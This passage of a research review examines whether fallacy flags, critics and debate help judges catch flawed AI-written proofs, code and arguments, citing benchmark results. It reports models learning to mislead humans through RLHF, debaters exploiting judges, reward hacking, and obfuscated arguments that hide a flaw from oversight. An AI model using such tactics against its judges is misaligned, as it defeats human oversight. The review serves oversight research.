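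| GPQA Diamond Plus (graduate-level science) | 382 of 396 solutions | GPT-4 drafted a deceptive solution, and an expert usually revised it | 20 experts, 17 with PhDs |
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 222 of 319 answers | GPT-4 answered exam questions | Two clinicians for each question |
| CELS (law, surgery and Lojban) | 372 of 452 arguments | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers to a question | Two or three experts for each sentence |
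| Python650 (programming) | 1,266 of 1,296 arguments | GPT-4 put bugs in half the programs, then argued for and against each program | Two programmers, with test cases for the bugs |

"Reliable" means that the experts found the question and its answer clear enough to use. Some purely technical errors involve the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. In one argument, the model began two phrases with words that can only end a phrase. The reasoning looks normal unless the reader knows what those words do.

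The errors in the medical dataset and CELS arose as models wrote answers or arguments. In the other datasets, people or models deliberately planted many of the errors. The experts who revised the science solutions were told to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of errors may therefore differ from what a deceptive model would produce.

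### Rejecting a solution without finding its flaw

The first experiments with *FindTheFlaws* used models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer models have since replaced. Their scores still show that a model can correctly judge whether a solution is flawed without identifying the error. The table covers the graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Flaw correctly identified | Correct solutions rejected |
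|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |

The first two columns of figures are shares of the flawed solutions. When o3-mini rightly rejected a solution, it failed to identify the error the experts had marked about a third of the time. It also rejected nearly half of the correct solutions, which suggests that some of its right verdicts came from a general tendency to reject solutions. On the medical questions, Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite tendency. It accepted every correct answer but rejected only 24 percent of the wrong ones and identified the flaw in 5 percent.

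Some of the gap comes from the scoring. A model had to find the *first* error, and people can disagree about where a misleading argument first goes wrong. To estimate how often, Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed solution. o3 then agreed with the experts about the first error in 78.5 percent of the science problems. The best result without the correct solution was 69.1 percent, so the room for improvement was smaller than the distance from that score to 100 percent. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions named the same error, which adds some uncertainty.

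### Right verdicts with faulty explanations

The hardest test in *FindTheFlaws* used explanations that reached the right verdict about a program for reasons that at least one annotator considered faulty. Annotators objected to 323 of the 648 explanations that reached the right verdict, or about half.

The best model identified the recorded flaw in 40.1 percent of these explanations, compared with an expert baseline of 26.4 percent. (The confidence interval printed beside 40.1 percent runs from 74 to 87 percent, so it must be a mistake.) In most cases, only one of the two annotators had noticed any problem. Recchia and colleagues used that annotator's comment as the correct answer and scored the other annotator against it, so an annotator who had reported no problem was bound to fail. The baseline therefore doesn't show that experts can find only about a quarter of such flaws.

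The baseline is better evidence that programmers disagree about what makes an explanation faulty. For the mountain program, GPT-4 also wrote an argument that correctly identified the bug. One annotator's only complaint was that the argument was "somewhat correct but should be more specific", and another reader could easily have accepted it without objection.

Even so, the difficulty matters for oversight. Recchia and colleagues reviewed common failures and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in explanations with a correct conclusion. A judge who can check the final answer has less reason to examine the model's reasoning closely.

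### Finding errors in difficult proofs

*Hard2Verify* tests whether models can find errors in much harder work. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it was false, lacked enough support or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 42 percent were wrong.

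The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps a verifier accepts and the share of wrong steps it catches. GPT-5 scored highest, at 86 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 25. Its published figures imply that it accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps but caught only about 14 percent of the wrong ones.

Many verifiers did far better on ProcessBench than on *Hard2Verify*. ProcessBench is an earlier test in which models find the first wrong step in a solution. Most of its problems have a single final answer, while most of those in *Hard2Verify* are open-ended.

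| Verifier | ProcessBench | *Hard2Verify*, same task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The newer benchmark also uses solutions from stronger models and applies a stricter standard to each step, so the drop has no single cause. But verifiers that were better at solving hard problems tended to rank higher. Pandit and colleagues suggest that some solving ability may be necessary for checking, which supports the view that a judge needs subject knowledge.

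Pandit and colleagues also report that when each of the three models checked its own solutions, it usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had originally got right. They infer that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the model it checks. This test is very easy to pass, though, because a verifier that marked every step as correct would score exactly the share of steps that were right, and catching a few errors would put it ahead. Claude Sonnet 4, which marked most steps as correct, could have passed this way.

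*QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares model judges with human experts on university-level proofs, found that models sometimes identified a fatal error and still awarded generous partial credit. Experts penalised circular reasoning and unstated assumptions much more consistently than the models did.

### How many errors a fallacy list would cover

Several studies sort mathematical errors by type, which allows a rough estimate of how many have a fallacy label. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) includes a test set of 77 proofs, 71 of them with planted errors. The last column matches each type to a label from the fallacy datasets where possible, counting loose matches.

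| Planted error | Count | Nearest fallacy label |
|---|---|---|
| Logical gap | 27 | Evading the burden of proof |
| Misapplied theorem | 18 | None |
| Conceptual error | 12 | None |
| Computational slip | 8 | None |
| Incomplete justification | 6 | Evading the burden of proof |

At most 33 of the 71 errors, or 46 percent, have a plausible label. The researchers planted logical gaps most often, partly because they are easy to control, so the real share could be quite different. The label would also be a poor guide, because every proof leaves out routine steps, and telling a harmless gap from a fatal one takes mathematical knowledge. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) found that o3-mini often described essential steps as "trivial", but mathematicians also use that word in sound proofs.

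The errors that models make on their own suggest that fallacy labels cover a lower share. Three of the ten error types that Guo and colleagues define have close counterparts among the traditional fallacies: generalising from a few cases, circular reasoning and dividing a problem into the wrong cases. None of these was among the four most common types, which were invalid deductions, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs. *Brains vs. Bytes* reports that invented facts were the most frequent error in four of the five models tested. Proof by example, which is much closer to a standard fallacy, was more common in problems that require a final answer.

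The error labels are uncertain too. Guo and colleagues had people check whether the judge model was right to pass or fail a proof, but not whether it had named the right type of error. The judge also tended to mark proofs as incomplete when they correctly used an unfamiliar theorem. In *GTBench* (2026), a set of graph theory problems, experts attributed the errors on one topic mainly to invented facts, while the model judge attributed the same errors to a wrong algorithm.

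A reasonable guess is that a standard list of fallacies covers well under half of the errors in advanced mathematical proofs. The studies don't allow a more exact figure, and they didn't examine medicine or law, where the proportion could differ.

### Formal verification

A judge doesn't have to recognise mathematical errors if a computer can rule them out. In formal verification, someone writes a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step, as reliably for hard theorems as for easy ones.

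This would settle the proof about cos x = sx. Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, contains a theorem for moving a limit inside a sum, and a proof that uses it won't compile without the bounds on the terms. The false claim about bounded sequences would fail as well.

*MA-ProofBench* (2026) tests models on writing Lean proofs in mathematical analysis, the field that deals with limits and infinite sums. Most failures occurred because the models cited definitions or theorems that don't exist in Mathlib or left part of the proof unfinished. Human experts had to recognise the invented theorems in *Brains vs. Bytes*, but in Lean an invented name produces an error message. Lean also exposes missing cases. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) lists incomplete case divisions among the errors that leave a proof with unsolved goals.

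A check can fail even when the original argument is correct, because the Lean version may contain a typing error or the checker may run out of time. The judge must also confirm that the proof contains no "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a step without proof.

The harder problem is checking that the formal statement means what the judge thinks it means. Suppose someone verifying the mountain program writes the requirement as "print the different heights among the top three". The faulty program meets that requirement, so a proof of its correctness would succeed. Someone still has to compare the requirement with the original task and notice that a height shared by two mountains should be printed twice.

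Formal verification would help very little with the clinical argument, because the key premise would enter as an assumption, as it did in the fallacy explanations that Huang and colleagues translated into Lean. Lean would accept either 30 seconds or 15 as the threshold for a raised prothrombin time.

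## Whether flawed arguments mislead judges, and whether criticism helps

When no proof checker applies, as with the clinical argument, a judge has to read the argument and decide. A tool that marks bad reasoning is worth having only if such reasoning often misleads judges and the tool helps them decide better.

### Correct answers that models give up

In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether fallacious arguments can make a model abandon a correct answer. Their benchmark, LoFa, contains 1,952 questions with a single verifiable answer, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust (oxygen). For nearly every question, language models wrote ten arguments for a wrong answer, each using a different fallacy. One argument is that sand is mostly silicon dioxide, so silicon must be the most abundant element. But silicon dioxide is more than half oxygen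 by weight, so the premise counts against the conclusion.

Each trial begins with the question alone and continues only if the model answers correctly. The model then reads the false claim with no argument for it, and the trial ends if it accepts the claim. Otherwise, it reads up to three fallacious arguments and answers the question again after each one. The score is the share of the remaining trials in which the model never switches to the wrong answer. Saying that it is unsure does not count as switching.

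The table gives scores for three of the six models on one set of general-knowledge questions.

| Fallacy | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 19% | 65% | 92% |
| Straw man | 46% | 61% | 86% |
| False dilemma | 54% | 70% | 90% |
| Appeal to authority | 81% | 39% | 74% |
| Circular reasoning | 89% | 77% | 97% |
| Red herring | 90% | 85% | 97% |
| Average of all ten types | 70% | 71% | 90% |

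Shen and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to fallacies that distract or distort. The results for equivocation and straw men support this, but red herrings, the plainest form of distraction, were among the least effective fallacies. GPT-4's weakness was appeals to authority, which made it abandon a correct answer in about 60% of trials. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its score by 7 to 13 points for most fallacies but lowered it by about 2 points for appeals to authority.

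The bare false claim is a useful control, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the fallacy. The models that wrote the arguments could also use invented facts that DeepSeek-R1 had produced to support the wrong answer. A model that accepts an invented statistic has been misinformed, but its reasoning may be fine. A better control would present the same invented facts in an argument with no fallacy. Comparisons between fallacies are more informative, because all ten arguments for a question were written from the same material. The gap between 39 and 85 percent for GPT-4 therefore suggests that the form of an argument matters too.

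All six models are now old, and newer ones may resist flawed arguments better. But the test covers only questions that the model could answer unaided, and a judge who doesn't know the answer would presumably be misled more often.

Models can also concede when their task is to point out a fallacy. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played a tutor who had to convince a student that a passage from a US presidential debate was fallacious. A second model played the student and defended the passage. A third model graded 1,000 of these dialogues and judged that the tutor held its position in only 9 percent of them. Some concessions may have been reasonable responses to a fair point from the student, but that is unlikely to explain so many.

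### How wording affects people

The best evidence on human readers comes from *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025). Four language models wrote 800 emotional versions of 200 short fallacious arguments from LOGIC, the quiz collection. The models swapped in loaded words or added a vivid image or personal story, and were supposed to leave the reasoning unchanged. Three crowdworkers read each argument, chose one of five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing it was.

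| | Original arguments | Emotional versions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as some fallacy | 91% | 86% |
| Macro-F1 for naming the fallacy | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average. Most arguments in both groups got the lowest rating, so the readers were rarely persuaded, even when they named the wrong fallacy. They found arguments much more convincing when they saw no fallacy in them. Missing a fallacy may make people easier to persuade, or people may look less hard for fallacies in arguments they already like.

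Part of the drop in detection may have occurred because some rewrites didn't keep the original fallacy. In a preliminary check of eight models, 89 percent of the rewrites kept it. Chen and colleagues then picked the models and methods that preserved it best, so the rate was probably higher in the main study. But even a few altered arguments would matter when the difference in detection is only five points.

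Like LOGIC, the study uses only flawed arguments, so it can't measure false alarms. Its arguments are also more emotional than most technical answers. It is still relevant to oversight because it shows that rewording an argument can make a flaw harder for people to recognise, even when the reasoning stays the same.

### Judges who hear only one side

A judge reviewing a model's answer usually has only that model's argument for it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) reproduced this situation by having a consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, choose an answer and argue for it to a judge model. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. The judges were about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right.

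Overall accuracy can hide this. On tasks where the judge and the consultant had the same information, the consultant chose the right answer 84 percent of the time, so a judge who always agreed would also score 84 percent.

Model judges also respond to features unrelated to an argument's quality. Kenton and colleagues found that the judges often favoured an answer because of its position in the list, and more so when judging a debate. Earlier research cited by Elasky and colleagues found that models prefer longer answers and their own writing. A fallacy flag would not directly correct these biases, but it might draw the judge's attention back to the reasoning.

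One-sided arguments can mislead people too. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges answered questions about short stories they hadn't read. A human consultant who had read the story argued for one of two answers, the wrong one half the time, and could show the judge short quotations. The judges chose correctly 74 percent of the time. In about half of their mistakes, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

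Those consultants were following instructions, but a model may learn to mislead without being told to. Wen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback can have this effect. Researchers have since tried using debate during training as a remedy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites one 2026 study in which debate reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

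### What critics and opponents add

Two early studies, Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), gave human evaluators critiques written by a model. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, the critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and in code, although critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced answers that were harder to criticise. Critics may therefore improve only enough to keep up with the answers they have to check.

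In a debate, the judge also hears an opponent's case. In the short-story experiment, judges who heard two human debaters reached 84 percent accuracy, ten points more than those who heard a consultant, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage. The design also favours debate in a way that doesn't apply to most technical answers. The judges couldn't read the story, so an opponent could help simply by quoting a passage the other side had left out, whereas someone reviewing a proof can already see every line.

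Kenton and colleagues found that when only the debaters could read the source text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When everyone had the same information, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate than it was when answering alone, but made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro (the same model as the debaters) less accurate. It made no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

Debate helped judges avoid the most worrying error, which is accepting a wrong answer that a debater chose for itself. Judges caught these wrong answers much more often when an opponent was present than when a consultant argued alone, but they were somewhat less accurate when the chosen answer was right.

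### A flaw that the judge heard about and missed

To see why debates fail, Kenton and colleagues read 24 transcripts that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems. Each problem states some facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and some rules, and asks whether a conclusion follows from them, so the judge needs no outside knowledge. One debater defends a correct chain of reasoning, and the other defends a chain in which some statements have gained or lost a "not".

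Eleven of the twelve failures came from the judge's own logical errors, and one came from the honest debater arguing poorly. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge didn't use that criticism.

The other twelve transcripts came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and failed for more varied reasons:

| Why the judge chose wrongly | Transcripts |
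|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater exploited this | 6 |
| The honest debater argued badly | 2 |
| The judge attended to only part of the question | 2 |
| The judge made a logical error | 1 |
| The judge needed outside information | 1 |

These counts don't measure how often judges fail, because the researchers selected only failures. They also come from one old model judging copies of itself. Still, they show that criticism can have no effect even when it is correct and the judge has everything it needs to solve the problem. A fallacy label gives the judge less information than the losing debaters did.

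Telling the judges to reason step by step before answering made no clear difference in some cases and lowered accuracy in others. Kenton and colleagues suspect that once weak judges had produced their own reasoning, they ignored the debaters' better reasoning.

### One objection does most of the work

Elasky and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The debate condition added a critic to a proposer defending its own answer, and the judge saw the full problem and answer throughout. The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from adding the critic and how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge did its own checking as well as summarising what it had read.

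| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from critic | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
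| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. The 14-point gain on code is partly due to the prompt. Simpler instructions improved the judge's performance without a critic, and the gain from adding one shrank to 7.3 points.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later exchanges, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. For reviewing a finished answer, one good objection seems to help about as much as a whole debate, and it takes much less computation.

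They propose that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two. With only five pairs, the experiment can't show whether both are necessary.

A simpler explanation is that judges copied the critic's verdict without reading the reasons. Copying would have given them exactly the critic's score, and in the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of that score. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, so copying wouldn't have helped. The transcripts suggest that the better judges did check, but the scores don't prove that checking improved their decisions. Testing that would require a condition in which the judge sees only "I disagree."

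### People reading debates

Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent test with people, recruiting 507 participants for five conditions. The questions covered 10 scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In one group, the exchange was a consultant's argument for one of the statements, which was false half the time. The other groups read a debate. The group sizes below are inferred from the published percentages.

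| What participants read | People | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| A debate, before discussing it with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| A debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The main result, a rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, is statistically significant but probably overstates the effect, because this group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. When people are unsure and guess again, their accuracy will tend to move back towards 50 percent whatever they read. If 92 people guessed at random, they would score 57.6 percent or higher about one time in eleven.

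The other groups make the finding more believable. The groups in the first three rows received the same treatment up to that point, and together they include about 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent. The final 59 percent is clearly better than guessing. A gain of about ten points is therefore a better estimate than sixteen. The consultancy group is too small to show precisely how much of this gain depends on having two sides.

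Participants' confidence was also related to their accuracy. About three-quarters of those who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, but combining several people's independent verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote raised it to 65 percent.

The title of the paper says that weaker models don't correct their judgements in the same way. Without any instructions about what to believe, they had much less to correct:

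| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Every model in the table except Gemma was far more accurate before reading a debate than the human participants were after reading one.

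Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50 percent. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by ten points and GPT-4o's by seven, similar to the gains for people. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. Being told to believe something is different from being mistaken, so this comparison is also imperfect. The results are better evidence for testing each judge separately than for a general rule about people and models.

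All of these questions were about facts. A participant could choose correctly without finding any flaw in one debater's reasoning, because the other had mentioned a convincing detail.

### Teaching people to spot fallacies

Training the judge is an alternative to flagging each answer. Shi and colleagues built LFTutor, a chatbot that teaches people about fallacies by arguing with them. It divides the learner's argument into a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumption that connects the two. It asks for evidence if there is none, asks about the assumption if it is missing or unclear, and offers a refutation only when the argument is complete. Its questions closely resemble Walton's critical questions.

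Twenty people each debated with LFTutor and with an ordinary chatbot about passages from presidential debates. They rated LFTutor 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness and the ordinary chatbot 3.35. The main results are ratings like these, not scores on a later test, so they show that people found the lessons useful but not whether people became better at recognising fallacies.

To test the training, researchers would give trained and untrained people new arguments to judge, some fallacious and some sound. The sound ones are essential because lessons about fallacies could easily make people suspicious of all arguments. Basic knowledge of fallacies doesn't seem to be enough by itself. The crowdworkers in the emotional-framing study averaged 3.8 out of 5 on a simple fallacy quiz before they started, yet their macro-F1 on the original arguments was only 0.56.

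Even very successful training in fallacies wouldn't supply the subject knowledge needed to recognise technical errors.

### A label, a location or something to check

The experiments on critics mix several kinds of help that a fallacy tool would need to separate. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a companion post to their paper, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case that shows the difference. The task was to write a program that builds a rooted tree, a set of n nodes branching out from a single root, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number, s. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The proposer's program treated the task as impossible only when s was smaller than n.

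That check is too weak. The root's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the smallest possible sum is

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

With three nodes the sum is at least 5, but the program would try to build a tree with a sum of 3. Working alone, the judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case in which the program fails. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself, traced a small example and rejected the program.

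A tool could have given the judge three quite different messages about this mistake:

| Kind of help | Possible message | What the judge still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Hasty generalisation" | Find the step and work out what is wrong with it |
| Located flaw | "The test for impossible inputs looks wrong" | Work out what the test should be |
| Checkable flaw | "Try three nodes and a sum of 3" | Draw the possible trees and add up the sizes |

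A rooted tree with three nodes can have only two shapes. If the root has two children, the sizes add up to 5, and if the nodes form a chain, they add up to 6. Someone who has never written a program could confirm that a total of 3 is impossible.

The tool's mistakes also do less harm when it points to a flaw the judge can check. If the critic's objection that a sum of 5 was impossible had been wrong, the judge would have found the tree that achieves it and dismissed the objection. A mistaken label can't be checked this way, so the judge has to reconsider the whole passage and may reject a good answer because the tool's output sounded certain.

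Pointing out a checkable flaw helps only if the judge checks it. In another case that Elasky and colleagues describe, a program worked for every input except zero, and the critic said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and confidently rejected the correct objection. Running the program once with the input zero would have shown that the critic was right, so a tool that can run code should do so and show the judge the result.

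Fallacy detectors label fallacies and, at best, locate them. A critical question can come closer to identifying a checkable flaw if it is specific, such as "What does the mountain program do when two heights are equal?" Some errors, such as the one in the clinical argument, have no short check.

### The experiment that would settle it

None of the experiments above gave judges fallacy flags on technical answers. A direct test would borrow the basic design that Elasky and colleagues used, with judges reviewing the same answers with and without help, but would vary the kind of help. Judges would be assigned at random to one of five groups:

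| Group | What judges see besides the answer |
|---|---|
| No help | Nothing |
| Sham flags | Passages highlighted at random |
| Label | The name of a fallacy, with no location |
| Location | The suspect passage, with no reason |
| Objection | The suspect passage and a way to check it |

The sham flags, which are placed at random, are included because any highlighting may make judges read more slowly or become more suspicious. The other flags would have to help judges more than the sham flags do to show that their content matters. All groups should have the same amount of time.

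About half of the answers should be sound, including some that follow the same schemes as common fallacies. The flawed half should contain both recognisable fallacies and purely technical errors, with results reported separately for each type. *FindTheFlaws* could supply many of the answers because experts have already marked the errors, although ideally more of the errors would be ones that models made on their own.

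The experiment also needs flags from both a real detector and experts who know where the errors are. The detector's flags, including its false alarms, would show how useful current tools are. The experts' flags would show the most that any detector could achieve, so if judges did no better with them, there would be little point in building a more accurate detector for this purpose.

The main measure should be H − F, where H is the share of flawed answers that judges reject and F is the share of sound answers that they reject, so that it counts both kinds of mistake. Suppose judges without help reject 60 percent of flawed answers and 20 percent of sound ones, a difference of 40 points. If labels raise those figures to 75 and 35 percent, the difference is still 40 points, so the judges have become more suspicious but no better at telling good answers from bad. Judges should also mark where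 they think the error is, so that a lucky rejection doesn't count as finding it.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in H from 60 to 70 percent, each group would need to judge about 360 flawed answers, plus a similar number of sound ones to measure F. With five groups and ten answers per person, that comes to about 360 people, or more if some judges are much better than others. Using both real and expert flags would add groups. With only about 90 verdicts per group, as in the main debate condition of Carro and colleagues' experiment, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

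A first version of the experiment could use model judges to save money, but human judges would still be needed because models and people respond differently to criticism. Repeating the best condition with only one flawed answer in twenty would also be useful, since judges may stop paying attention to the flags after a long run of sound answers and false alarms.

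## Long arguments with one hidden flaw, and training against a detector

A critic can point to a checkable flaw only after finding it. In a long argument, both the critic and the model it criticises may be unable to find the flaw, even if they both know that the conclusion is false.

### An argument too long to search

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe how this problem arose in 2020, when they ran debates between people on physics questions. They had already changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics. Cross-examination, for example, exposed debaters who relied on ambiguous wording. But no rule stopped a dishonest debater from giving what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a few wrong steps that neither side could locate.

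A simple example uses a number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater could divide the possible factors into ranges, claim that each range contains none, and conclude that the number is prime. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn that finding factors is unusually hard, a warning sign that the physics arguments lacked.

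An honest argument can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it contains a mistake somewhere. In both cases the judge hears one debater defend a long argument while the other says there is a mistake but doesn't identify the faulty step. If the judge checks a step, it will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

Suppose an argument has 200 steps that all have to hold, and exactly one is wrong. A judge who checks ten at random finds it 5 percent of the time, and would have to check 180 to find it 90 percent of the time. Clean checks are also weak evidence that the whole argument is sound. A judge who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that one step is wrong should still put it at about 49 percent after finding ten random steps correct.

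A long argument can be unreliable even when each step is almost certain. If an argument has 200 steps and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 percent. In the physics debates, judges often needed at least 99 percent confidence in a single statement to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

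A detector with a 10 percent false-positive rate would flag about 20 of the 199 sound steps. If it also reliably flagged the wrong step, the judge would have about 21 steps to look at, and ten checks would find the mistake nearly half the time. But a detector no better at the subject than the debaters would flag the wrong step about as often as any other. Ten checks among the flagged steps would then find the mistake 5 percent of the time, the same as with no detector.

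Random checking works when an argument is short, or when it would take many errors to overturn its conclusion. If the conclusion failed only when 20 of the 200 steps were wrong, ten random checks would find at least one of the errors about 66 percent of the time. Argument mining has not been tested as a way to recognise such cases, but it might help a judge do so, because a map that separates linked premises from convergent ones shows whether a single error would overturn the conclusion.

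### Putting odds on the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a form of debate in which nobody has to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, answers a question and defends its answer. A second model, the estimator, only assigns probabilities, starting with the probability that the main claim is true. Each round then has five steps:

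1. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The protocol works out what these imply for the current claim, and the prover gains points if it bet in the right direction and loses them if it didn't.
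5. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the claim is small enough for a person to judge directly, and that verdict settles the final bet.

Suppose the prover gives five subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim an 80 percent chance of being true while giving no chance that all five are true together. If the prover picks one at random and bets that 80 percent is too low, and a person then judges it, the prover gains 0.2 points four times in five and loses 0.8 points once in five. Its average gain is

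0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

A prover that can't find the flaw in its own argument therefore gains nothing from these bets.

The method's guarantee depends on two assumptions about honest arguments. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then

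probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. With 300 studies, 200 are favourable, and about 50 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 200/50, or 4. In the argument with 200 linked steps, one error is enough, so ρ is 200.

This seriously limits the method in technical work, since most proofs resemble the 200 linked steps more than the drug studies. When an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, the method rejects them even though the answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these rejections because they err on the side of safety. An honest estimator can still win on average against a wrong answer. They suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and leave less formal subclaims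 to the estimator.

The result is a theorem, with no experiments on language models. It shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the proof constructs one using the true answers, so real training would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> for q subclaims, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. Three researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem, and joined the paper as co-authors.

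### Training with fallacy information

In prover-estimator debate, the points are meant to serve as a training signal. Developers could get a much simpler signal from a fallacy detector by rewarding a model for writing arguments that the detector doesn't flag.

The closest published test is by Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*. They started with short arguments of 5 to 20 words for or against a position, and had ChatGPT write four fallacious alternatives to each, which gave 7,872 pairs. They then trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, to prefer the good argument in each pair. Their method also made the model classify the fallacy in the bad argument, with a larger penalty for mistakes on common types:

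total loss = preference loss + λ × classification loss

The number λ sets the weight given to the classification. GPT-4 then looked for fallacies in the arguments the models wrote. The table compares each model after this training with a version trained only to imitate good arguments.

| Test topics | Model | Faulty generalisation | All other fallacies | Any fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 from the same dataset | Llama 2 7B | 27.5% → 7% | 7% → 10% | 34.5% → 17% |
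| 400 from the same dataset | Mistral 7B | 23% → 9.5% | 9.5% → 10% | 32.5% → 19.5% |
| 100 from another source | Llama 2 7B | 17% → 18% | 41% → 27% | 58% → 45% |

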